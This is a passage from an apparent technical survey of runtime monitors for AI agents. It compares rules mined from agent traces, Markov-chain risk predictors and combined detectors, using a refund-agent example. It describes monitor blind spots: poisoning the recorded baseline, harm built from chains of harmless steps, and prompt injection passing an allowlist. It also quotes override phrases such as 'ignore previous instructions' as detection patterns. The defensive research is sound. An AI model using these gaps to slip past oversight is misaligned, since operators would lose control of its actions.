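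The study also tested the machines on altered versions of real runs. On three sets of customer-service runs, they rejected 93% to 95% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped, but only 61% to 80% of runs with one step missing. This is a serious weakness for the shop, because an agent that skips approval leaves out a step.

Building the graph from successful runs alone does not always make it better at detecting failures. For the customer-service agents, successful and failed runs produced identical machines, so a graph of the successful runs would have accepted the failures too. The two groups differed only in how often they took each step. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the successful runs used 9 of the machine's 25 states and the failed runs used all 25. But the 16 extra states came from rare formats of tool output, so they may have little to do with the agent's mistakes.

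Frequencies can still be useful. Failing SWE-agent runs tend to repeat themselves, and *Automata from Agent Traces* tests two alarms based on this. The looser one requires a certain level of repetition and a minimum number of different states, and fires on average about a third of the way through a run. The stricter one uses only a repetition threshold, which is set higher. Because 84.3% of the runs fail, the table also includes, for comparison, a hypothetical monitor that flags every run. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

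| Alarm | Failures caught | Alarms that are correct | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Looser rule | 95.5% | 85.9% | about 84% |
| Stricter rule | 45.1% | 95.6% | about 11% |

The looser rule's precision of 85.9% is only 1.6 points higher than flagging every run would achieve. If it stopped the runs it flagged, it would end most of the successful ones. The stricter rule misses more than half of the failures, but it flags failing runs about four times as often as successful ones.

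### Rules from instructions

A developer can also extract rules from the agent's instructions, which describe what it should do regardless of what it has done so far. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to find rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) and in the descriptions of the agent's tools. The model may include only rules that the text states explicitly. These rules cover the agent's messages, the order of its actions, forbidden pairs of tool calls and the arguments it may pass to tools. For an airline agent, AgentPex found 68 rules about messages and 36 about the order of actions.

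LLM judges then compare a finished run with these rules, so AgentPex is an audit tool rather than a runtime monitor. Sharma and colleagues tried it on 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave the run a perfect score, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. AgentPex flagged four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which the airline's instructions forbid. It also flagged some of the agent's wording and the agent's failure to check the reservations again after cancelling them.

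That last objection came from a plan the language model wrote for the task, so it has less authority than a rule in the instructions. But combining messages with tool calls did break a written rule, and a monitor that learned from high-scoring runs would have learned this behaviour.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies the same idea while the agent works. Language models translate a written manual into temporal rules about the order of calls and logical limits on their arguments, and the monitor reuses both for every task. Another language model labels the free text in requests and tool results, so a wrong label can make the monitor misjudge an event even if its rules are right.

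The translation can also go wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures are a reason to check extracted rules before enforcing them, although they don't measure MENTOR's accuracy, since it uses different formal languages.

Written instructions and recorded behaviour can each supply rules that the other lacks. AgentPex can find the $200 limit if the shop's instructions mention it, even when every recorded run breaks it. Only a monitor that learns from behaviour can turn an unwritten pattern into a rule, such as the agent always paying refunds to the account that paid for the order.

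### Whether the record should decide what is allowed

TraceAegis and Praetor both rely on the inference that the agent should be allowed to do what it did in the recorded runs, and little else. Rare but legitimate actions are one problem for this inference. Suppose a bank occasionally rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired, and the agent sends the money to a new card. *Automata from Agent Traces* gives a formula for how many runs a developer needs in order to see every permitted step at least once:

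$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

Here $r$ is the number of different steps to observe, $p$ is the chance that the rarest one appears in a given run, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of missing any of them. For SWE-agent, with 51 steps, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives about 693 runs. If the refund to a new card happens in one run in 500, the shop needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that step at least once.

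Praetor discards a state if the record contains fewer than three continuations from it, since limits learned from one or two examples are unreliable. With this threshold, the shop would need about 3,150 runs for the same 95% chance. Keeping every state would require fewer runs, but a single mistake in the record would become a permitted action.

Discarding rare states doesn't remove common bad behaviour. Because of the 400 late approvals, the shop's record contains payment and approval in both orders. TraceAegis would probably put the two steps on the same level and accept them in either order. It also assumes that new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones, so later good behaviour wouldn't correct the error.

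Praetor can go wrong with much less bad data. Its limit for refunds made right after a look-up depends on the largest recorded amount. One unapproved $900 refund among thousands of small ones would raise that limit from $208.95 to $945. The minimum of three examples would not prevent this, because the many small refunds would keep the state in the graph. Dang assumes that someone has verified the recorded runs as harmless, and treats attacks on the record as outside Praetor's guarantees.

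Human review helps with rare actions. When Praetor blocks a call, a person can approve it, and the next scheduled update, perhaps that night, adds the new step to the graph. The first customer with an expired card would have to wait for a refund, but later customers might not. The agent can't extend its own permissions just by repeating an action.

This kind of review can't find bad habits, because the reviewer sees only blocked calls and Praetor never blocks a habit it has learned. To find them, someone has to read the mined rules before the monitor enforces them. A person can do this for a state machine with 25 states or for TraceAegis's conditions, which are written in words. It is harder for Praetor's graph of the customer-service agent, which has 620 permitted steps, and nobody can read a text limit that consists of a 384-number average and a distance.

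The shop could shorten the review by comparing the mined rules with its written ones and reading only those that conflict. A mined rule that permits payment before approval would be easy to spot. The reviewer should preferably not be one of the managers who approve refunds at the end of the shift, because the rule might look correct to them.

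## Predicting a rule violation from past behaviour

With the approval rule alone, the shop's monitor can recognise a forbidden payment but can't estimate how likely one is, which it can do using recorded runs. In the designs described here, people choose which situations to treat as separate states, usually because a rule mentions them, and the probabilities of moving between states come from the recordings. *Automata from Agent Traces* instead derives the states themselves from the kinds of step that occur in the recordings.

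### Protocol machines with learned frequencies

Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, built a forerunner of these monitors for network traffic. They wanted the low false alarm rate of hand-written specifications like Ko's, but these tend to miss floods and scans, in which each packet may be legal.

They wrote state machines for IP, the protocol that carries packets across the internet, and TCP, which manages connections. In a simplified version of the IP machine, the machine moves to "packet received" when a gateway receives a packet from outside. The gateway normally passes the packet to a computer inside the organisation, and the machine moves to "done". If nothing happens for 60 seconds, the machine takes a "timeout" transition instead. Timeouts are legal and occur occasionally, for example when the gateway can't find the recipient.

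The learned part counts how often each transition occurs, over periods from a millisecond to about 15 minutes. It keeps separate counts for individual senders and recipients. Because network traffic comes in bursts, Sekar and colleagues recorded the distribution of counts rather than the average. The system raises an alarm when a count is well above the highest seen in training.

An attacker looking for target computers sends packets to many addresses without knowing which ones exist. Most of the packets reach no computer, so the number of timeouts jumps. The detector catches this without a written rule about scanning. The shop could catch the hundred $199 refunds the same way, with a state machine for refunds that keeps a count for each receiving account.

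Sekar and colleagues tested the detector on simulated network traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had recorded for a 1999 evaluation. It found all 43 scans and denial-of-service attacks that they counted as within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. Some of the scans had just three packets. The scope was fairly narrow. They left out attacks visible only inside the network, a few with corrupted recordings and, because the detector needs repetition, six types of attack that depend on a single packet.

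They also used the method to look for email viruses on a test network with 400 simulated users. It detected all seven outbreaks that had got past the other defences, taking 2 to 36 minutes, and raised no false alarms. But they had tuned it to react only once a virus was out of control, so the lack of false alarms isn't surprising.

Sekar and colleagues write that the combination is worth more than "the sum of its parts". That is plausible for scans, since the timeout count exists only because someone specified the timeout. But they report results only for the combination, so the size of the gain is unknown.

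### From a trace to a probability

Sekar's detector uses frequencies to decide whether current behaviour is unusual. The same frequencies can be used to calculate what is likely to happen next. Wang and Sun (2025) do this for AI agents in *Pro2Guard*; a 2026 revision renames the system ProbGuard. One of their reasons is that some rules, such as one against a self-driving car hitting another vehicle, are useless if the monitor only detects violations after they happen.

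To set up ProbGuard, the shop would first write predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. Three would be enough for the approval rule: the agent has drafted a refund above $200, a manager has approved it, and the agent has paid it. Each combination of true and false values is a state. In the forbidden state, the agent has paid the refund but no manager has approved it.

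ProbGuard then reduces each recorded run to a sequence of these states and counts the moves between them. It divides each count by the total number of moves out of the starting state to estimate the probability of that move. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state.

The recordings will be missing some possible moves. ProbGuard adds a small imaginary count for a missing move, as a baseline can, but only if the move makes sense. For example, it wouldn't add one for a paid refund becoming unpaid.

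Finally, ProbGuard calculates the probability, for every other state, that the agent will eventually reach the forbidden one. While the agent works, the monitor identifies the current state and intervenes if that state's probability is above a threshold. It uses AgentSpec's responses, such as stopping the run or prompting the agent to reconsider.

The household version took an average of 430 milliseconds to calculate a probability. But the chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate all the probabilities in advance and look them up. With 32 states, that reduces the delay to under 50 milliseconds. Each extra predicate can double the number of states, so a detailed model soon needs a lot of computation.

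### The refund agent as a Markov chain

Suppose the shop's recordings give the following probabilities, with finished runs treated as safe unless the agent made an unapproved payment:

| Current state | Unapproved refund draft | Unapproved payment | Back to open ticket | Safe ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ticket | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unapproved refund draft | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Let $x_0$ be the risk of an unapproved payment from an open ticket, and $x_1$ the risk from an unapproved draft. The risk from a state is the average of the risks from the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. An unapproved payment has a risk of 1 and a safe ending has a risk of 0, so

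$$x_0 = 0.1\,x_1,\qquad x_1 = 0.3 + 0.5\,x_0$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x_1 = 0.3 + 0.05\,x_1$, so $x_1 = 0.3/0.95 \approx 0.316$ and $x_0 \approx 0.032$. The draft's risk is slightly above 0.3 because an agent that goes back to the open ticket may draft another refund.

With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor does not act on open tickets and stops the run at the draft, one step before a possible violation. But about 68% of the runs it stops there would have ended safely. The shop could avoid these unnecessary stops by waiting for the payment request and blocking it if there is no approval, which the written rule already does. Prediction is therefore more useful when the last step can't be blocked or when blocking it would be too late.

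Wang and Sun give a similar example with a household robot. The forbidden state is a metal fork inside a microwave that is switched on. The estimated risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside, so a threshold between these figures lets the monitor intervene before the robot switches the microwave on.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) also uses a Markov chain to predict violations by agents. The chain's states record what data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions can be reversed. *SafetyDrift* reports sharp "points of no return" for some types of task but not for others, so a threshold that works for one of the shop's jobs may not suit another.

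*SafetyDrift* also reports that every agent in its experiments would eventually commit a violation if nobody supervised it. This can sound alarming even when the risk at each step is small. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation at every step is certain to commit one if it never stops working, but the chance is 18% within 20 steps and 63% within 100. The shop would need to know the risk over the length of a normal run.

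### What the chain forgets

In the refund example, the chain treats a reopened ticket like a new one. Suppose managers refuse some drafts and the customers then press the agent to try again, so that 40% of reopened tickets lead to another draft, compared with about 8% of new tickets. New tickets are so much more common that the overall figure is still 10%, so the chain in the table doesn't change. It gives a reopened ticket a risk of 3%, but the true risk is 15%.

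The shop can fix this by adding a predicate for whether a manager has already refused a refund. The chain then has separate states for new and reopened tickets. Wang and Sun use the same approach for traffic laws that depend on earlier events. At each moment, they check whether the car has broken the law during the last 100 recorded time steps and store the answer as a predicate. Their revision can also combine the chain with an automaton that tracks a temporal rule, so each state includes the progress through the rule.

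These fixes work only if somebody knows which part of the history matters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes looking for problems by fitting Markov chains to agent traces, with success and failure as the possible endings, and testing statistically whether the chain describes the traces well before using it to make predictions. The shop could do a simple version of this test by comparing what happens after new tickets with what happens after reopened ones. A large difference would show that the two shouldn't share a state.

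### Fewer hazards and fewer finished tasks

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini, with tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards. They fitted a chain to 30 recorded runs of each task. The table shows separate results for stopping the run and for warning the agent so that it can reconsider. A run can count in both columns, because an agent may finish its task and still create a hazard.

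| Set-up | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 30% risk | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| ProbGuard, warn above 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented about 94% of the unsafe runs, but the agent completed less than a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent was a much better compromise because it cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Some unsafe runs remained because the agent could ignore the warning.

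AgentSpec halved the number of unsafe runs without reducing the number of completed tasks. It did better on both measures than ProbGuard did when ProbGuard stopped runs above 50% or 70% risk. ProbGuard was safer than AgentSpec only at settings that prevented the agent from finishing many tasks. The AgentSpec figures come from the 2025 version of the work and are missing from the table in the 2026 revision. A household that can accept an occasional failed task but not a fire might still choose ProbGuard, but the results don't support using it as a general replacement for rules.

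ProbGuard also used about 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than AgentSpec. But this comparison used the version of ProbGuard that stops runs, and stopping a run early reduces token use.

### Early warnings on the road

The driving experiments used Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars, in seven simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a broken traffic law. The 2025 version reports that ProbGuard predicted all seven, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead, with a risk threshold of 30%.

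All seven scenarios ended in a violation, so they couldn't reveal false alarms. The 2026 revision tests for false alarms on safe drives from six kinds of scenario. It expresses thresholds as the probability of staying safe, so its threshold of 0.7 means a 30% risk. The table lists all thresholds as risks, with warning times from the 2025 version and false-positive rates from the revision.

| Alarm above | Violations predicted | Warning time | False-positive rate |
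|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |
| 50% risk | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% risk | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |

The revision calls the 70% setting practical because it causes no false alarms. But if the 2025 warning times still apply, ProbGuard gives almost no warning at that setting. At the setting that gives the longest warnings, it raises a false alarm on every safe drive.

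One scenario, a difficult left turn, suggests why. Wang and Sun publish the estimated collision risk for three states in which the car is still driving. The estimate is 57% when another vehicle has priority, and 42% or 47%, depending on the car's speed, when nothing with priority is ahead. A 30% threshold would raise an alarm in all three states. The difference between the estimates is too small for a threshold to separate dangerous moments from ordinary ones.

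### What the statistical guarantee covers

Wang and Sun also offer a guarantee for ProbGuard's estimates, of a type known as "probably approximately correct". If $x$ is the true risk and $\hat{x}$ is the estimate, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat{x}-x|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true risk in at least 95% of cases. That would be good enough for the refund agent. The draft's risk of 0.316 would stay above the threshold of 0.2 even if it were ten points too high, and the open ticket's risk of 0.032 would stay below it even if it were ten points too low.

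Wang and Sun calculate that this guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for the household agent, depending on the chain, and between 185 and 1,016 for the car. They used 30 in the experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results in the tables, although they argue that the monitor works well in practice with fewer runs.

Thirty runs would be far too few to model the shop. They would contain only about three unapproved drafts, and there is a 38% chance that none would lead to an unapproved payment. The household agent was easier to model from a small number of runs because about 40% of its unmonitored runs became unsafe.

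The lower figure for the car also depends on the stronger assumption that a route to a collision is impossible if it never appears in the recordings. This assumption follows from Wang and Sun's decision to leave out imaginary counts for the car. The car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of time steps, and its chances of moving to another state are often below one in 100,000. Adding imaginary counts to such rare moves would make the required number of recordings impractically large.

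Even with enough recordings, the guarantee covers only errors in estimating the chain's probabilities, not errors in choosing its states. If the shop combined new and reopened tickets into one state, a million recordings would give a precise estimate of 10% for the chance that an open ticket leads to a draft, but the estimated risk for reopened tickets would still be wrong.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

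When a monitor has few records, it can use a range for each probability. Suppose the shop starts offering refunds as gift cards and has recorded five unapproved drafts, none of which led to an unapproved payment. A simple count gives an estimated risk of zero. But if the true risk were 45%, there would be a 5% chance that all five drafts were safe. A cautious monitor would use a figure near the top of the range until it had more data.

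*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in simulations of robots and aircraft. It uses hidden Markov models, in which the monitor has to infer the true state from imperfect observations. For example, a landing plane can detect vehicles on the runway only through its cameras. The refund agent has a similar problem with receipts, since the trace records what is written on a receipt but not whether the receipt is genuine.

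Every probability in the model starts with a range of almost 0 to 1, which narrows as data accumulates. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges. During training, it looks for observations that still leave the risk very uncertain and runs more simulations from the states that could have produced them. In one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor with about two thirds of the data. The shop could do this only in a test environment, since it can't put real customers into a chosen situation.

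In a simulation of two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences. The model with ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error. Across the smaller benchmarks, its false-positive rate stayed close to that of an ideal monitor. In another version of the robot simulation, the model with ranges took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary model.

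Skurka and colleagues also compared it with two methods that predict risk directly from observations without modelling the system. Both were less accurate, but one was designed for systems without random behaviour, so the comparison wasn't very demanding.

Ranges don't solve the problem of missing states. When Skurka and colleagues hid some variables in a model of the game Snakes and Ladders, the version with ranges still underestimated the risk for some sequences. It did so less often than the ordinary model, but its mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

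No method learned a usable monitor for the two largest benchmarks, which simulate a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway. One has 10,760 states. The other is a simplified version of a 21,520-state model, used because the full model didn't finish within the 12-hour limit. Every method's risk estimates were far from those of the ideal monitor, although the ranges still made the errors safer. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the training too early and that violations were too rare in these simulations. Rare violations would also make it hard to learn a monitor from recordings of an agent that usually follows the rules.

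## When two parts detect more than one

A second part makes a monitor slower and more expensive and adds false alarms, so it is worth having only if it catches bad runs that the first part misses. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) makes the case for having one. Checks against written rules are explicit and repeatable but find only what the rules cover. A language model that reads the trace recognises more kinds of suspicious behaviour, but it costs more, takes longer and may raise false alarms. Lunt and colleagues made much the same argument about rules and statistical profiles in 1988.

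If the learned part is a baseline, the argument for pairing it with rules has four premises:

1. Written rules miss harm that nobody foresaw.
2. A baseline catches some of that harm.
3. The two parts make their mistakes on different runs.
4. The monitor can join the two verdicts in a way that keeps most of the extra detections without passing on every false alarm.

### Harm that no rule mentions

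Rules often name particular tools. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules for one group of tasks caught almost no attacks in another. A rule about posting to a Slack channel, for example, does not stop an agent from leaking the same information by email. The shop would have this problem if it let its agent issue gift cards, because the approval rule covers only refunds.

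Other rules check only whether a tool call works. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test with 374 planted errors that kept each call in the correct format. A rule-based check fired on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the errors. The altered calls ran normally, so the check had no failure to detect.

But rules can list permitted actions instead of bad ones. Under this default-deny policy, the monitor blocks everything else, as the graphs mined from recorded runs do. For an agent with a job as narrow as handling refunds, this may well be the best protection available.

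Even with default-deny, permitted actions can do unforeseen harm. The hundred $199 refunds, for example, all use a tool the agent needs. Sequeira and colleagues describe a similar problem with Progent, a defence based on allowlists. In some of their tasks the user wants to email a contact named Lily, and in others an attacker's hidden instruction tells the agent to email her. An allowlist that includes her address lets the attack through, but leaving it out blocks the legitimate email. In their tests, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues developed a rival system, so these figures may not show Progent at its best.

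An allowlist learned from one model can also block harmless runs by another. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, a list learned from one model's clean runs blocked 50% to 90% of harmless Slack runs when the agent used Llama or Mistral instead. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports the same trade-off for file protection, where three operating-system controls blocked all six tested ways of tampering with an agent's memory file but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

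*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) adds detection to preventive controls because people misconfigure those controls and attackers get around them. Its design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, compares the agents' audit logs with a baseline and raises an alert about new kinds of action or abnormal call rates. The paper presents only a design and does not measure how much the baseline would catch.

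### Harm that looks ordinary

*An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) compares written rules with an isolation forest, a statistical method for finding outliers, on the same university account data. It reports F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which run from 0 for a detector that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. For "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from places too far apart for one person to travel between in the time available, the rules scored 0 and the isolation forest 0.468. This supports the second premise. But both scored 0 on the abuse of dormant accounts, and a neural network that reads sequences of events scored only 0.019. An intruder who revives an old account can behave like any other user during the session, and the session's features don't show how long the account had been idle.

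A baseline can therefore find only harm that is unusual in something it measures. The shop can close some of these gaps, but not all, by adding another feature, such as refunds per recipient. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* points out that if an attack and an authorised action leave the same record, a detector that reads only that record has to give them the same score. The refund on a forged receipt, for example, leaves the same record as a legitimate refund.

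Attackers can also cause harm through a series of ordinary steps. Kekatos and colleagues note that STAC's attacks succeed more than 90% of the time because each call in the chain looks harmless. A baseline that scores each call separately would probably miss these attacks, while one that tracks the order of calls is more likely to catch them. This objection doesn't refute the second premise, which is only that a baseline catches some unforeseen harm.

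### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose the shop's rules have a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and its baseline has a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one part doesn't change the chance that the other makes a mistake on the same run. If the monitor raises an alarm when either part fires, it misses a bad run only when both parts do:

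$$\text{recall}=1-(1-0.60)(1-0.70)=0.88$$

$$\text{false-positive rate}=1-(1-0.01)(1-0.05)=0.0595$$

If the monitor requires both parts to fire, the rates simply multiply:

$$\text{recall}=0.60\times 0.70=0.42$$

$$\text{false-positive rate}=0.01\times 0.05=0.0005$$

In 10,000 good runs, the rules alone would raise 100 false alarms and the baseline alone would raise 500. A monitor that alarms when either part does would raise 595. Requiring both parts to alarm would reduce that to 5, but the monitor would miss more than half of the bad runs.

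Independence is a strong assumption, since both parts read the same trace. If half of the bad runs are blatant and half are subtle, the rules might catch every blatant run and 20% of the subtle ones, while the baseline catches every blatant run and 40% of the subtle ones. Their recalls are still 0.60 and 0.70, but raising an alarm when either part flags a run now catches only 76% of bad runs, because both parts catch the same blatant runs.

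The parts can also specialise in different kinds of bad run. In another example, half of the bad runs break a rule and half are merely strange. The rules catch all of the rule-breaking runs and 20% of the strange ones, while the baseline catches all of the strange runs and 40% of the rule-breaking ones, so together they catch every bad run.

| Pattern of errors | Recall if either part fires | Recall if both must fire |
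|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Same easy runs | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Different specialities | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The separate recalls are the same in every row, so the shop can't use them to predict what a second part will add. The gain over the baseline alone is 6 points in one case and 30 in another. It would be zero if the baseline caught everything the rules catch.

The false-positive rate varies much less. The rules flag only 1% of good runs, so if either part can raise the alarm, the rate is between 5% and 6%, however the errors overlap. Correlation matters more if the shop requires both parts to fire. The rate could then be as high as 1%, which is 20 times the figure for independent errors. This could happen if a legitimate but unusual type of request, such as a refund to a new card, tended to trigger both parts.

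### When one part is redundant

Adding a weak part can do more harm than good. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of Cisco's rule-based scanner for tools that use MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents). The scanner flagged 15.9% of 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of 1,140 sessions in which no attack took effect, so it did no better than chance. A trained classifier caught 93.6% of the malicious sessions with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If the two detectors' errors were independent, adding the scanner would raise recall by one percentage point and could raise the false-positive rate to about 20%.

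*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) goes further and concludes that its trained models, which flag malicious tool descriptions, don't need to be combined with rules. That conclusion is reasonable for the rules it considers, which are mostly keyword patterns and so a cruder way to detect the same malicious descriptions. But the shop's approval rule checks whether a manager approved the refund, which a classifier can't determine from tool descriptions. The models were also trained on labelled attacks, so the result doesn't show that a baseline makes rules redundant.

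### Keeping the gain and losing the false alarms

*Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, calls combining different intrusion detectors a well-known way to improve performance, but warns that it can raise the false-positive rate. One possible remedy is to require more votes for an alarm. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in computer systems, requiring only one or two votes produced a great many false positives, while requiring six or seven missed many real attacks. Three to five worked best. A monitor with two parts can require only one vote or two, so it has no middle setting.

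A cascade offers more choice, but its design can prevent the second part from catching what the first misses. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a monitor with 170 rules and an optional LLM judge. The monitor consults the judge only about actions that the rules mark as doubtful, then keeps the more severe verdict. By default, it allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so the judge never examines harm that nobody foresaw. An operator can instead send unmatched actions for review, but the judge would then have far more to review.

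Sequeira and colleagues tested the stages of Agent-Sentry separately. Its LLM judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. The full cascade allowed 96.4% and blocked 96.8%, so it missed fewer attacks but stopped more harmless runs. The cascade's clearer advantage was speed, adding an average of 0.073 seconds per run compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge. The judge's good result also depended on a carefully tuned prompt. With a plainer one, it allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

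### The Sentinel Agents study

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested several detectors alone and together on the same messages. Their monitor reads what a group of agents write to one another in a shared conversation. In the revision of 9 November 2026, it has three parts:

- Four text patterns look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", words such as "password", the names of sensitive files, and attempts to switch on a "developer mode".
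- A behavioural check looks for more than eight messages from one sender within ten seconds, repeated phrases and unusually long messages.
- An LLM judge scores each message for five types of risk and flags it if any score reaches a threshold. Gosmar and Dahl used two small models for this, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B.

None of these parts is a baseline fitted to recorded runs. Gosmar and Dahl set the behavioural check's limits by hand, and the check compares a message only with the same sender's earlier messages in that conversation. Their study therefore tests whether combining detectors helps in general, but can't show how well a learned baseline and written rules work together.

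Grok 4.7 wrote the 1,000 test messages, half of them attacks. Many of the benign messages were deliberately difficult, including authorised data exports and discussions that quoted attacks. Two people checked a sample of 100 messages, and each agreed with at least 98 of the attack-or-benign labels. The monitor raised an alarm if any active part fired.

| Active parts | Attacks caught (of 500) | Benign messages flagged (of 500) | F1 |
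|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 130 | 50 | 0.382 |
| Behavioural check | 28 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 4, patterns and behavioural check | 419 | 84 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3, patterns and behavioural check | 276 | 58 | 0.662 |

The other two parts caught no attacks that Gemma 4 had missed, and adding them raised the number of false alarms from 57 to 84. Together they caught 158 attacks, so if their errors had been independent of Gemma 4's, they would have caught about 26 of the 81 it missed. They caught none because the patterns found only attacks that Gosmar and Dahl had graded as easy, and Gemma 4 had already caught all of those.

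The test messages partly explain this overlap. An attack's difficulty grade depended largely on whether it contained the phrases that the patterns match, so the patterns were unlikely to catch the harder attacks. The benign messages often included the same phrases, which made false alarms more likely. On real traffic, the patterns might catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms.

Qwen3 missed far more attacks than Gemma 4, so the other parts had more to find. They caught 59 of the 283 attacks Qwen3 missed, fewer than the 89 or so expected if their errors were independent of Qwen3's. Adding them raised F1 from 0.596 to 0.662, but it also raised false alarms from 11 to 58. This trade-off looks better in a test where half of the messages are attacks than it would in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez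 and Shahraki, 2026) examines this problem in detail.

Gosmar and Dahl also tried a cascade. They let only two of the patterns, those for sensitive files and "developer mode", raise an alarm by themselves, and left all other messages to the judge. With Gemma 4, the cascade caught 419 attacks and raised 57 false alarms, the same as Gemma 4 alone. It avoided the 27 extra false alarms caused by adding all the patterns. With Qwen3, it caught 232 attacks and raised 23 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.615.

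Gosmar and Dahl call the two patterns "high-precision", but the patterns added 12 false alarms to Qwen3's 11, so at least 12 of the 89 messages they flagged were benign. They added no false alarms to Gemma 4's only because Gemma 4 had flagged the same benign messages.

### A second part or a better threshold

Gosmar and Dahl used the same thresholds for both models, so they checked whether Qwen3's low recall was due to poor judgement or to generally lower risk scores. They scaled all its thresholds by a common factor, chose the factor that gave the best F1 on one half of the messages, and tested it on the other half. This lowered Qwen3's thresholds to 60% of their original values and raised its F1 on the test half from 0.562 to 0.798.

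| Qwen3 set-up | Tested on | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | All messages | 0.434 | 0.022 |
| Original thresholds, patterns and behavioural check | All messages | 0.552 | 0.116 |
| Lower thresholds | Test half | 0.689 | 0.041 |

Lowering Qwen3's thresholds improved recall more than adding two parts did, and the false-positive rate was about a third as high. The rows come from different sets of messages, but the test half wasn't easier, since Qwen3's recall on it with the original thresholds was only 0.397. Much of the apparent benefit of combining detectors therefore came from compensating for a badly set threshold. Gosmar and Dahl didn't report whether the patterns and behavioural check still help Qwen3 after this change. For Gemma 4, new thresholds raised F1 only from 0.876 to 0.885.

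Almost any detector catches more attacks if its owner accepts more false alarms, which is a serious objection to many claims for pairing. A pair needs to catch more attacks than its better part does at the same false-positive rate. The shop should therefore compare the pair's recall of 0.88 with the baseline's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.0595, not with the baseline's recall of 0.70 at 0.05.

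The patterns and the behavioural check may still be worth having for their speed. On a laptop, each took less than 0.1 milliseconds for 95% of messages, while Gemma 4 averaged 9.5 seconds per message and Qwen3 averaged 5.6 seconds. At those speeds, a judge can raise alarms after delivery but can't hold every message for inspection. The cascade settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without the judge, which would cut about 14 minutes from Gemma 4's running time of more than two and a half hours.

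### Where two parts complemented each other

Almost all of those messages were isolated, so the behavioural check had little conversation to analyse. Gosmar and Dahl therefore ran it and the patterns on 100 synthetic conversations, half of them attacks, with 7 to 12 messages each. They didn't run the LLM judge on this set.

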